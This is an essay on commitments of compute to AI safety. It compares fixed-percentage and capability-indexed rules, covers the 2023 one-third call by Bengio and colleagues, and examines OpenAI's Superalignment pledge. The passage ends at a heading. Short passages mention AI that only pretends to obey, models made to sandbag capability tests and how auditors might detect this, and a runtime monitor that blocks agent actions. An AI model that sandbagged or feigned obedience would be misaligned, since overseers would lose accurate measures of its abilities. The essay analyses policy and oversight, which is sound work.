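# Fixed-percentage and capability-indexed commitments of compute to AI safety

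## What a promise of compute for safety has to specify

A commitment of compute to AI safety is a promise by an AI developer, or a proposed rule for developers, to reserve part of a company's computing power for work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023, and a group of researchers has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats both as forerunners of newer proposals to slow development of the strongest AI systems and move compute into safety research.

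A fixed-percentage commitment keeps the promised share of compute constant, while a capability-indexed commitment raises it as the systems become more capable. Either kind can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on details other than the percentage.

### Compute and the uses that compete for it

Compute, or computing power, is the work that specialised chips do in training, testing and running AI systems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. In training, chips run an algorithm over a large amount of data to produce a model, which then needs chips every time someone uses it. The usual unit of compute is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*,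 suggest converting chip-hours into hours of one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100.

Gan divides the compute of a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable models, into three uses. Capability research makes models more capable and includes experiments, data generation and training. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. External inference is running finished models for customers, such as to answer questions or write code.

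The training run that produces a released model uses a small share of research compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs for its released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Safety researchers therefore compete for chips mostly with other people's experiments, and a rule that covered only large training runs would miss most capability research.

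Capability research, safety research and serving customers all draw on the same chips. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If x, s and i are the shares for these three uses, then x + s + i = 1, and an extra percentage point for safety has to come from the other two. A commitment that fixes only the safety share lets the company choose where to cut. It could take all the extra safety compute from the customers' share and continue capability research at the same pace. To prevent this, the commitment can also set a minimum share for serving customers or a maximum share for capability research.

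*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, gives two reasons why safety research needs many chips. Some research programmes need large experiments ahead of time to work out the science. Researchers have to train and probe models to learn whether a safety method works, and a result on a small model may not carry over to a large one. Safety also takes compute at runtime, when monitoring systems watch the models at work. Anthropic's monitor, for example, checks what its AI agents are about to do and stops dangerous actions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the company. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000.

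IT之家 also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute does not directly measure the whole safety effort. A company could hire a hundred good safety researchers and barely change that share. Compute is still a useful unit for promises because it is scarce and countable. In a filing that Gan cites, Anthropic states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had, so chip-hours spent on safety are unavailable for other work. Anthropic also calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

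### The blanks

A promise of "twenty percent for safety" is too vague to check. The developer also has to state what counts as safety work, what total the percentage is taken from and over what period, what would change the share (if anything), who checks compliance, and what happens if the developer breaks the promise.

What counts as safety is probably the hardest of these to settle. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Capability gains from work that a company counts as safety research are called capability spillovers. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Under their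 definition a developer gets no credit for mixed work, while a lax definition would give it credit for nearly all of it and let it meet a target by relabelling existing or unrelated work as safety work.

The denominator, the total behind the percentage, matters just as much. Dean and Larsen give an example of how one company might divide its compute: 64 percent for capability research, 19 percent for customers, 2 percent for customer traffic that feeds back into training, 4 percent for classifiers that watch for misuse, 4 percent for research with minimal effect on capabilities, and 7 percent idle. If all the research with minimal effect on capabilities is safety research, the safety share is 4 percent of total compute but nearly 6 percent of research compute. If the company also counts the misuse classifiers as both safety work and research, the safety share of research compute rises to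 11 percent, even though the allocation hasn't changed.

Published percentages also need a stated denominator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in July 2026. If a company uses half its compute for research and development, 6 percent of that half is 3 percent of its total compute.

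Anthropic's estimate covers a single week, from July 13 to July 20. A week may be unusual, for instance if a large training run has just ended. A long period is worse when compute is growing fast, because the developer can leave safety until the end. Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months, and it promises safety an average of 20 percent of all its chip-hours over four years. Three quarters of its chip-hours fall in the final year, so it could give safety nothing for three years, then 27 percent in the fourth, and still meet the commitment.

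A capability-indexed commitment also needs a trigger. The think tank IFP describes an "if-then" approach that specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, sets a threshold, and moves resources toward safer uses if a company exceeds it. The developer then has to say what it measures and on which models. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to see test results for internal models too, since a company may not have released its strongest system.

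Developers disagree about which measure to use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

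The promise also has to specify who checks it, and the company itself is the weakest choice. Dean and Larsen propose a verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a company reports every two weeks or so how it divides its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data. An auditor can count chip-hours fairly easily, but needs judgement and access to the code to decide whether an experiment was really for safety.

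The promise also has to specify what happens if the developer breaks it. If the only consequence is embarrassment, a developer under competitive pressure can accept that and break the promise. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures through a channel that punishes misreporting, starting with the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53 and moving later to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Penalties for misreporting would not apply to a company that truthfully reports a missed target, so the commitment needs a separate penalty for missing it.

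### Four ways to write the promise

Let K(t) be the developer's total compute at time t, S(t) the compute it owes to safety, and C(t) a score for the capability of its best model. Nearly every commitment then takes one of four forms:

- Fixed amount: S(t) = A, where A is a set quantity of compute.
- Constant share: S(t) = s·K(t), where s never changes.
- Stepped share: S(t) = s₀·K(t) while C(t) is below a capability threshold θ, and S(t) = s₁·K(t) once C(t) reaches θ, with s₁ larger than s₀.
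- Continuously rising share: S(t) = f(C(t))·K(t), where f is a function that increases with the score and stays below 1.

A commitment may use only part of the developer's total compute K(t) as its denominator, such as research compute R(t). The developer can then shrink its obligation by moving work out of that category.

The amounts of compute required by the different forms of commitment can grow far apart over time. In a small example, a developer starts with 100 units of compute, doubles it every six months, and must initially give safety 10 units under every form. Its capability score starts at 160 and rises 5 points every six months. The stepped share rises from 10 to 25 percent when the score reaches 175. The continuous share rises by one percentage point for each point the score rises.

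| Month | Total compute | Score | Fixed amount | Constant share | Stepped share | Continuous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 160 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 6 | 200 | 165 | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| 12 | 400 | 170 | 10 (2.5%) | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) |
| 18 | 800 | 175 | 10 (1.25%) | 80 (10%) | 200 (25%) | 200 (25%) |
| 24 | 1,600 | 180 | 10 (0.6%) | 160 (10%) | 400 (25%) | 480 (30%) |

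The doubling rate is fast but plausible. Gan also uses it, and notes that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's committed compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which means it doubles every seven or eight months.

At such rates, a fixed amount of compute falls to well under 1 percent of the total within two years. OpenAI's pledge was a fixed amount, even though it was stated as a percentage, because the percentage applied to the compute the company had secured by the date of the pledge.

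A constant share, by contrast, provides sixteen times as much compute after the same two years without anyone revising the promise. It is less clear how reassuring this is, because compute for capability research also grows sixteenfold if its share holds. In Gan's model, the pace of learning about safety depends on the share of compute that goes to it, not the amount, so growth alone does not speed up learning if the share is constant. The growing amount is more reassuring if a given experiment needs the same amount of compute regardless of the company's size.

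The stepped and continuous rules require the same commitment at month 18, but they respond differently to small changes in the developer's score. If the developer has 800 units of compute, scoring 174 instead of 175 lowers its commitment by 120 units under the stepped rule and by 8 under the continuous one. A jump that large gives the developer a strong reason to keep its score just below 175. The continuous rule has no such jump, but every point raises the commitment, so the parties have a reason to argue over each one.

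### The dispute over indexing

A developer can commit to a fixed share immediately, because it requires only a count of chip-hours and a definition of safety work, not a theory of when AI becomes dangerous. But the share stays the same whether the company's models are harmless or close to escaping its control. Total compute is a poor measure of danger because a company may double its chips just to serve more customers, and a better algorithm can make models more capable without new chips.

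A share indexed to capability can follow the danger more closely than a fixed percentage, if someone can measure capability. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks and gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

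Epoch AI's ECI scores are better suited to comparing models than to writing contracts. Epoch AI warns that a score means nothing in isolation, so a rule has to use differences between scores; doubling the safety share when the score doubles would make no sense. Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, new data can also shift an old model's score slightly, which could move a model across a threshold even though the model hasn't changed. A developer and its auditor would therefore have to agree on one frozen version of the index. A highly specialised model can also get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field, which is a problem if that field is AI research. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests a measure that concentrates on risky capabilities, such as automating AI research.

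Indexing would also reverse the developer's incentives. Companies currently have good reason to make their models look strong, and Epoch AI notes that some developers optimise for the benchmarks. If a high score obliged a company to give more compute to safety, it would have a reason to make its models deliberately underperform on capability tests, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of training to underperform. That seems plausible, but it requires much deeper access than counting chip-hours does.

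Even with a perfect measure, people would disagree about when safety work matters most. The AI Futures Project argues that holding AI research to a constant percentage of compute gains extra time mostly at low capability levels, and that time is worth more later, when the risks are higher and smarter AI systems can help with the safety work. In Gan's model, however, safety knowledge reduces every later risk, so knowledge acquired early protects more of what follows. A stepped share can accommodate both views if s₀ is already substantial. A developer that sets s₀ near zero is betting that the work can wait until the threshold and that the test will show when the threshold has been reached.

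## The 2023 call for one-third of AI research budgets

The best-known request for a fixed safety share came in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper that 24 researchers published on October 24, 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit. They included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics. One co-author was pleased that leading Chinese and Western academics had written the paper "with no participation from industry". By the time *Science* published a revised version in May 2024, however, co-author Jeff Clune was advising Google DeepMind and another co-author, Anca Dragan, had taken a post there.

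### The request

In a single sentence, Bengio and colleagues called on "major tech companies and public funders" to put at least "one-third of their AI R&D budget" towards "safety and ethical use". They described this as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The comparison is loose, because a one-third share would still leave capabilities with twice as much as safety if they received the rest of the budget. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, or half the budget, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet.

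The October version lists five areas of research. Researchers would learn to oversee AI systems that can produce false but convincing output, keep systems reliable in unfamiliar situations, and understand their inner workings. They would also detect dangerous capabilities earlier and prepare for failures so far seen only in theory, such as a system that only pretends to obey.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the Science version by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, keeps the share and the addressees but rewords the purpose, directing the money "towards addressing the above R&D challenges and ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The list above that sentence grew to nine areas, adding reducing bias and reflecting the values of many populations, testing whether a system is inclined to use its dangerous abilities, assessing risk to society, and building defences against AI-enabled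 cyberattacks, biological threats and influence operations. Neither version sets a deadline for reaching one-third, names anyone to check it, or proposes a penalty for falling short.

Four of the co-authors also convened a meeting of scientists at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, that month. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the resulting statement. The signatories asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" on AI safety, a narrower wording because it leaves out "ethical use". They also asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion", but did not say what total the proportion applied to.

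### A third of the money and a third of the chips

In all these texts, the proposed safety spending is a fraction of a research budget, which pays for salaries, data and grants as well as chips, and normally leaves out the cost of serving customers. A company can therefore spend a third of that budget on safety while giving safety much more or much less than a third of its compute.

Suppose a company has a research budget of $10 billion, of which $7 billion pays for compute and $3 billion for people and everything else. It spends another $7 billion on compute for customers. It owes safety $3.33 billion, and can divide that money in very different ways:

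| Safety money for people and other costs | Safety money for compute | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 billion | $1.33 billion | 19% | 10% |
| $1.00 billion | $2.33 billion | 33% | 17% |
| $0.33 billion | $3.00 billion | 43% | 21% |

A company can manipulate a share of spending more easily than a share of chip-hours. It could charge its safety teams the full market price for chips while charging other teams only what the chips cost to run, and so reach one-third with fewer chip-hours. It could also shrink the research budget by recording large training runs as product development.

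Still, money was a reasonable choice for the proposal's aims. The Science version argues that safety problems cannot be solved by "simply using more computing power to train bigger models" and need dedicated research and engineering. Safety researchers may still need a lot of compute for experiments, but the request centres on people. Government agencies and companies also both have money, whereas they don't both have large numbers of chips. After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Semafor reported that safety researchers who wanted compute on the scale of the big technology companies would have to work for them. A public funder could give a third of its grants to safety and still leave the researchers it funds unable to run frontier-scale experiments.

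### Why so much, and why a third

The main arguments for a large increase are that safety research is neglected and urgent. Bengio and colleagues noted that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while many safety problems had received comparatively little work, so more research might well make progress. They thought preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. They also argued that until researchers find ways to make AI reliably safe, a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who will take the risk.

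The Science version adds an estimate, absent from the October text, that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. It cites two sources, which define the field differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at three technical areas. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) used what it calls a "very broad definition". ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research.

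ETO's estimate is weak evidence about budgets because it counts articles, not what the research cost. It also leaves out unpublished research, which is a serious gap when the subject is what companies do internally. The estimate is also dated, since safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has risen several-fold since 2023.

Bengio and colleagues assert the one-third figure without deriving it, and even a perfect measure of current spending would not show that it is the right share. They introduce it with "Given the stakes", and the only work they cite for it is a 2021 survey of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. They do not estimate what each problem would cost to solve, or the point at which another dollar for safety would be worth no more than a dollar spent elsewhere.

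### Capability triggers in the same paper

Both versions of the paper called for commitments indexed to capability as well as a fixed share. They asked major AI companies to promptly set out "if-then" commitments, in which a company names the safety measures it will take if it finds particular red-line capabilities in its systems, meaning abilities that require those measures. Company safety frameworks follow the same pattern. The paper asked for outside scrutiny of the if-then commitments but not of the one-third.

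The Science version, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," also calls for government policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Requirements would become strict if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed.

But the paper never connects the two requests. The one-third share for safety does not rise when a system crosses a red line, and the if-then commitments concern safety measures in general, not a share of spending. There is a decent case for keeping them separate. Research takes years, so money that arrives only after a dangerous capability appears may arrive too late, whereas a developer can restrict a system's release or tighten its security fairly quickly. According to the paper, evaluations can also sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", and a fixed floor for research spending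 still applies when the tests miss something.

### Objections

One-third is a round number, and its supporters have not treated it as exact. In June 2024 Hinton suggested 20 to 30 percent of computing resources, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, another co-author, said one-third "should be the minimum", in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a University of Oxford press release for the Science version.

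The natural reply is that the exact percentage matters little when current spending is so far below any of the suggested numbers. A company at 5 percent should spend more whether the right answer is 20 or 50. Borrowing a number from another industry is not clearly better. The pseudonymous ptd (2026) bases the figure in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* on the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes to safety. But nuclear plant builders mostly pay for protections that engineers already understand, while an AI developer would be paying to discover which protections work.

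Gan's model offers some support for committing early. Among its constant-share rules, choosing a share before knowing how safety research will turn out does little harm, unless safety work also advances capabilities. That is a big exception, because much research does both. A number that is good enough for an open letter may also not be good enough for a law, since a regulator who fined a company for spending 30 percent would need some reason why 30 was too low and 33 was not.

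A more practical worry is that the field could not spend so much money well. Organisations are short of senior researchers who can choose good problems and supervise newcomers. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, so plenty of people want to do the work, but more money does not quickly turn them into experienced researchers. If companies had to spend the money anyway, they might fund weak projects, or outbid universities and nonprofits for the few people who could run strong ones.

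A company that spends 5 percent of its AI research budget on safety and has four years to reach one-third would have to raise that share by about 60 percent a year. If its research budget also doubles every year, its safety spending would have to more than triple annually. ETO found that the number of AI safety articles grew 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, or about 33 percent a year. Article counts are only a rough comparison for spending, but the gap is large.

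Philanthropists may face the same problem. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving, a major funder of safety work, depended on two stock-market listings. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, was running on a $36 million grant, and the new money would be more than a thousand times that amount each year.

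Companies have options that outside funders lack, however. They already employ many capability researchers with relevant skills, and can move some of them to safety along with their chips. They can also spend much of the money on compute for larger experiments and for monitoring, which does not require a supervisor for every extra dollar. For governments, Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody manages to make it. These pay for results, so a shortage of good researchers leaves the money unspent instead of wasted. (It would also leave the funder short of its third, unless money set aside for a prize counts.)

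On balance, the shortage of people is a good argument for increasing the share gradually rather than jumping immediately to one-third, but a much weaker argument for staying at 5 percent. In the open letter *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded employees to leave. If many of them did, the companies would find it harder to spend a third of their budgets well on safety, though universities and nonprofits might find it easier.

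The phrase "safety and ethical use" creates the opposite problem, because a company might comply without doing anything new. The company with the $10 billion research budget might already spend $0.5 billion on dedicated safety research, $1.5 billion on making its products more reliable, $0.7 billion on bias testing and content filters, and $0.7 billion on a cybersecurity product. Each item fits either the Science version's list or "ethical use", and together they make up 34 percent of the budget.

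ETO also used a very broad definition and still found that only about 2 percent of published articles were safety research, so broad wording alone does not bring the share to a third. But a company with a quota to meet would have a reason to stretch the definition, unlike the people who wrote those articles. The call included present harms such as bias on the view that present and future risks often share mechanisms and solutions. That is a fair argument for funding both, but it does not help an auditor decide what to count. There is also no standard definition, so ETO had to write its own. The Ditchley wording would exclude some of the content filters, but probably not the reliability work. A commitment would need a list of eligible projects and an outside reviewer to apply it.

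### Reception and later versions

*Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (Mukherjee, 2023), a Reuters report, opened with the one-third figure. VentureBeat noted that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thought current AI risks did not call for such urgent measures.

When the Science version came out seven months later, co-author Philip Torr was still asking for a move from "vague proposals to concrete commitments". The University of Oxford press release compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Stuart Russell, another co-author, stressed that the paper called for strict government regulation, not voluntary codes written by industry. The one-third allocation, however, was a request to the organisations that would have to fund it.

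By 2025 Hinton had returned to the one-third figure. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he suggested that companies devote "like a third" of their computing power, rather than of their research budgets, to safety research. This can cost far more than the 2023 request. The example company spends $14 billion on compute, including what it uses for customers, so it would have to devote about $4.7 billion of compute to safety research instead of $3.3 billion of general research money. CBS News asked the AI companies what share of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number.

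No company or government appears to have adopted the one-third share, of either money or compute. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic estimated the share at 6 percent of research compute for July 2026. That is less than a fifth of what Hinton had suggested, even though it is measured against the smaller base of research compute. In November 2026 Hinton was still making the same complaint, telling Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that people were "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to live alongside a superintelligent AI.

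## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new research team called Superalignment and promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" to the team's problem over four years. This was less than four months before Bengio and colleagues asked companies for a third of their research budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise. The announcement had left most of the terms open, so both sides could find support in it.

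### The announcement

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The new team was to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, explained that existing methods would not be enough because they depend on people judging a model's behaviour, and people cannot reliably judge a system far smarter than they are. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a vast amount of compute to do the remaining alignment research. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

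Sutskever and Leike stated the compute promise twice in their announcement, in different words. They first wrote that OpenAI was starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". They later wrote that the 20 percent was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years, called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", and said they expected many teams to contribute.

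Leike soon described the pledge without its qualifications. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Anyone who saw only the tweet could reasonably have expected the pledge to cover a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would ever use.

### What the team received

OpenAI allocated its chips through a budget that it reassessed every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, that the Superalignment team got far less than 20 percent in the regular budgets and that senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source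 told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. If that source is right, the firing and its aftermath don't fully explain the lack of compute, and OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge.

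Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them isolated. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that members of the old team were doing similar work on other teams, but that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on long-term AI safety were still at the company.

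Kahn relied on half a dozen anonymous sources, who feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. People who lost a dispute over compute may describe it unfairly, and Kahn cites no usage records. But all the sources agreed that the team never came close to 20 percent, and Leike complained about compute under his own name. OODA Loop carried a similar account from a person on the team, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions and does not appear to have published any figure that contradicts the account.

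According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the April 2026 New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour, so if that figure is a share of chips, the team's share of computing was smaller still. Tech Brew does not specify whether the percentage is of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later. This matters because the same percentage of the later total would be more compute.

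### Whose compute it was

In July 2024 five US senators (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent "of its computing resources" to safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. The wording was unfortunate because OpenAI could avoid giving a percentage by answering yes.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding the commitment and had always intended it for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. He did not say how much compute safety work had received so far. Altman repeated the point in a post reproduced by NDTV, saying that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of its compute to safety efforts "across the entire company".

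Critics replied that OpenAI had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and that people inside and outside the company had understood the compute to be for the team. If OpenAI had meant something else, they argued, it had failed to correct the misunderstanding for a year.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the compute was not meant only for the new team, because Sutskever and Leike had assigned it to a problem and expected other teams to work on it. But Kwon and Altman also widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI had described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and disinformation. For example, a content filter for ChatGPT would count towards the pledge as Altman described it in 2024, but hardly towards the original one.

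The most natural reading, which falls between the two positions, is that OpenAI promised a fifth of the 2023 compute to research on controlling superintelligent AI, whichever team did it. OpenAI could have kept that promise while refusing chips to Superalignment only if other teams were using a great deal of compute on the same problem, and Kwon did not point to any such teams.

The definition may have loosened further since then. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If safety-adjacent work counts, a large AI company would probably use at least a fifth of its 2023 compute on it.

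### Twenty percent of a frozen total

The pledge was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total compute shrank as the company grew. If a company's total compute doubles every year, 20 percent of its 2023 compute equals 1.25 percent of its 2027 total.

OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Friar (2026), the company's finance chief, puts it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, which the industry often uses to describe the size of a fleet of chips. If compute tripled every year for four years, it would reach 81 times the starting amount, and a fifth of the original stock would be about a quarter of one percent of the total.

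Twenty percent in every year is a fairly generous reading of "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". Under the first reading, safety gets a fifth of the 2023 stock for the whole period. Under the second, the four yearly portions add up to 20 percent, so safety gets a quarter as much compute.

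| July of | Total compute, tripling yearly (2023 = 1) | "20% each year", as share of current total | "5% a year", as share of current total | "20% each year" if the total only doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 2024 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 2025 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 2026 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 2027 | 81 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 1.25% |

The tripling columns are approximate because they extend Friar's growth rate back to July 2023 and forward to July 2027. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats the gigawatt figures as year-end values, which would put the July 2023 total nearer 0.12 gigawatts than 0.2. Using 0.2 as the base makes little difference. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, according to Quartz (2026). A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.4 percent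 of 10 gigawatts, the bottom of that range.

Power use also understates the growth in computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's power use roughly tripled during 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew to about four and a half times its earlier level, from the equivalent of 384,000 H100 chips to 1.74 million.

The word "secured" could also imply a larger amount. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) shows that meeting this goal meant signing contracts. Ten gigawatts is about five times what OpenAI was running at the end of 2025. If the company was also counting contracts in July 2023, the pledge could have been worth several times the amounts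 in the table. The announcement gave no quantity in chips, dollars or gigawatts that would settle this.

The gap between what people heard and what OpenAI may have meant is therefore enormous. At a steady tripling, a constant 20 percent of all OpenAI's compute over the four years would come to about 18 times as much as "20% each year" of the 2023 stock, and about 73 times as much as "5% a year". (The 20 percent compute overhead that OpenAI attributed to new safety monitoring in August 2026, reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is a different quantity altogether.)

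### When the compute was due

Kahn's source mentioned another possible schedule, in which safety would get 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the 20 percent in the fourth. That makes the New Yorker's figure less conclusive than it looks.

By May 2024 OpenAI's total compute would have been about two and a half times its July 2023 level. "20% each year" of the 2023 stock would then have equaled about 8 percent of the May 2024 total, and "5% a year" about 2 percent. If the team got 1 to 2 percent of the May 2024 total, it received between half and all of what "5% a year" required. If it got 1 to 2 percent of the 2023 stock, it received too little for "5% a year" but as much as the late schedule allowed. The team's share clearly fell short only if OpenAI owed 20 percent each year, and even then OpenAI could say that other teams had used the rest. The old hardware is also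 arguably consistent with the wording, since the compute secured by July 2023 might well consist of chips from that time.

Spending late was reasonable on research grounds. The plan was to build an automated researcher first and then scale it up, so most of the compute would be needed at the end. The team also had only about 25 people. At the roughly 1.45 kilowatts per chip that Epoch AI assumes, a fifth of 0.12 gigawatts would power about 16,000 H100s, or more than 600 per person. The team would probably have struggled to use that much in its first few months.

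But this doesn't explain why managers refused the requests. The team was asking for more compute while using far less than the pledged 20 percent, so its use was limited by what managers approved rather than by a lack of ideas. If the company had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it could also have told the team.

Late delivery would also take a much smaller share of OpenAI's compute. If that compute keeps tripling each year, OpenAI's chips will do as much work in the fourth year as the July 2023 stock could do in about 49 years. A fifth of the July 2023 stock, reserved for four years, would do as much work as the whole stock could do in 0.8 years. OpenAI could therefore give safety no compute for three years and still deliver everything it owed under "20% each year" with about 1.6 percent of its compute in the fourth.

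The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can maintain until then that it has not broken the literal promise. If the pledge covers safety work across the whole company, OpenAI may well have kept it already, since devoting an average of a little over 2 percent of its compute to such work since July 2023 would be enough to deliver the full amount. Meeting the pledge this way would not have helped the researchers who needed chips in early 2024.

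### Who could check, and what it cost to fall short

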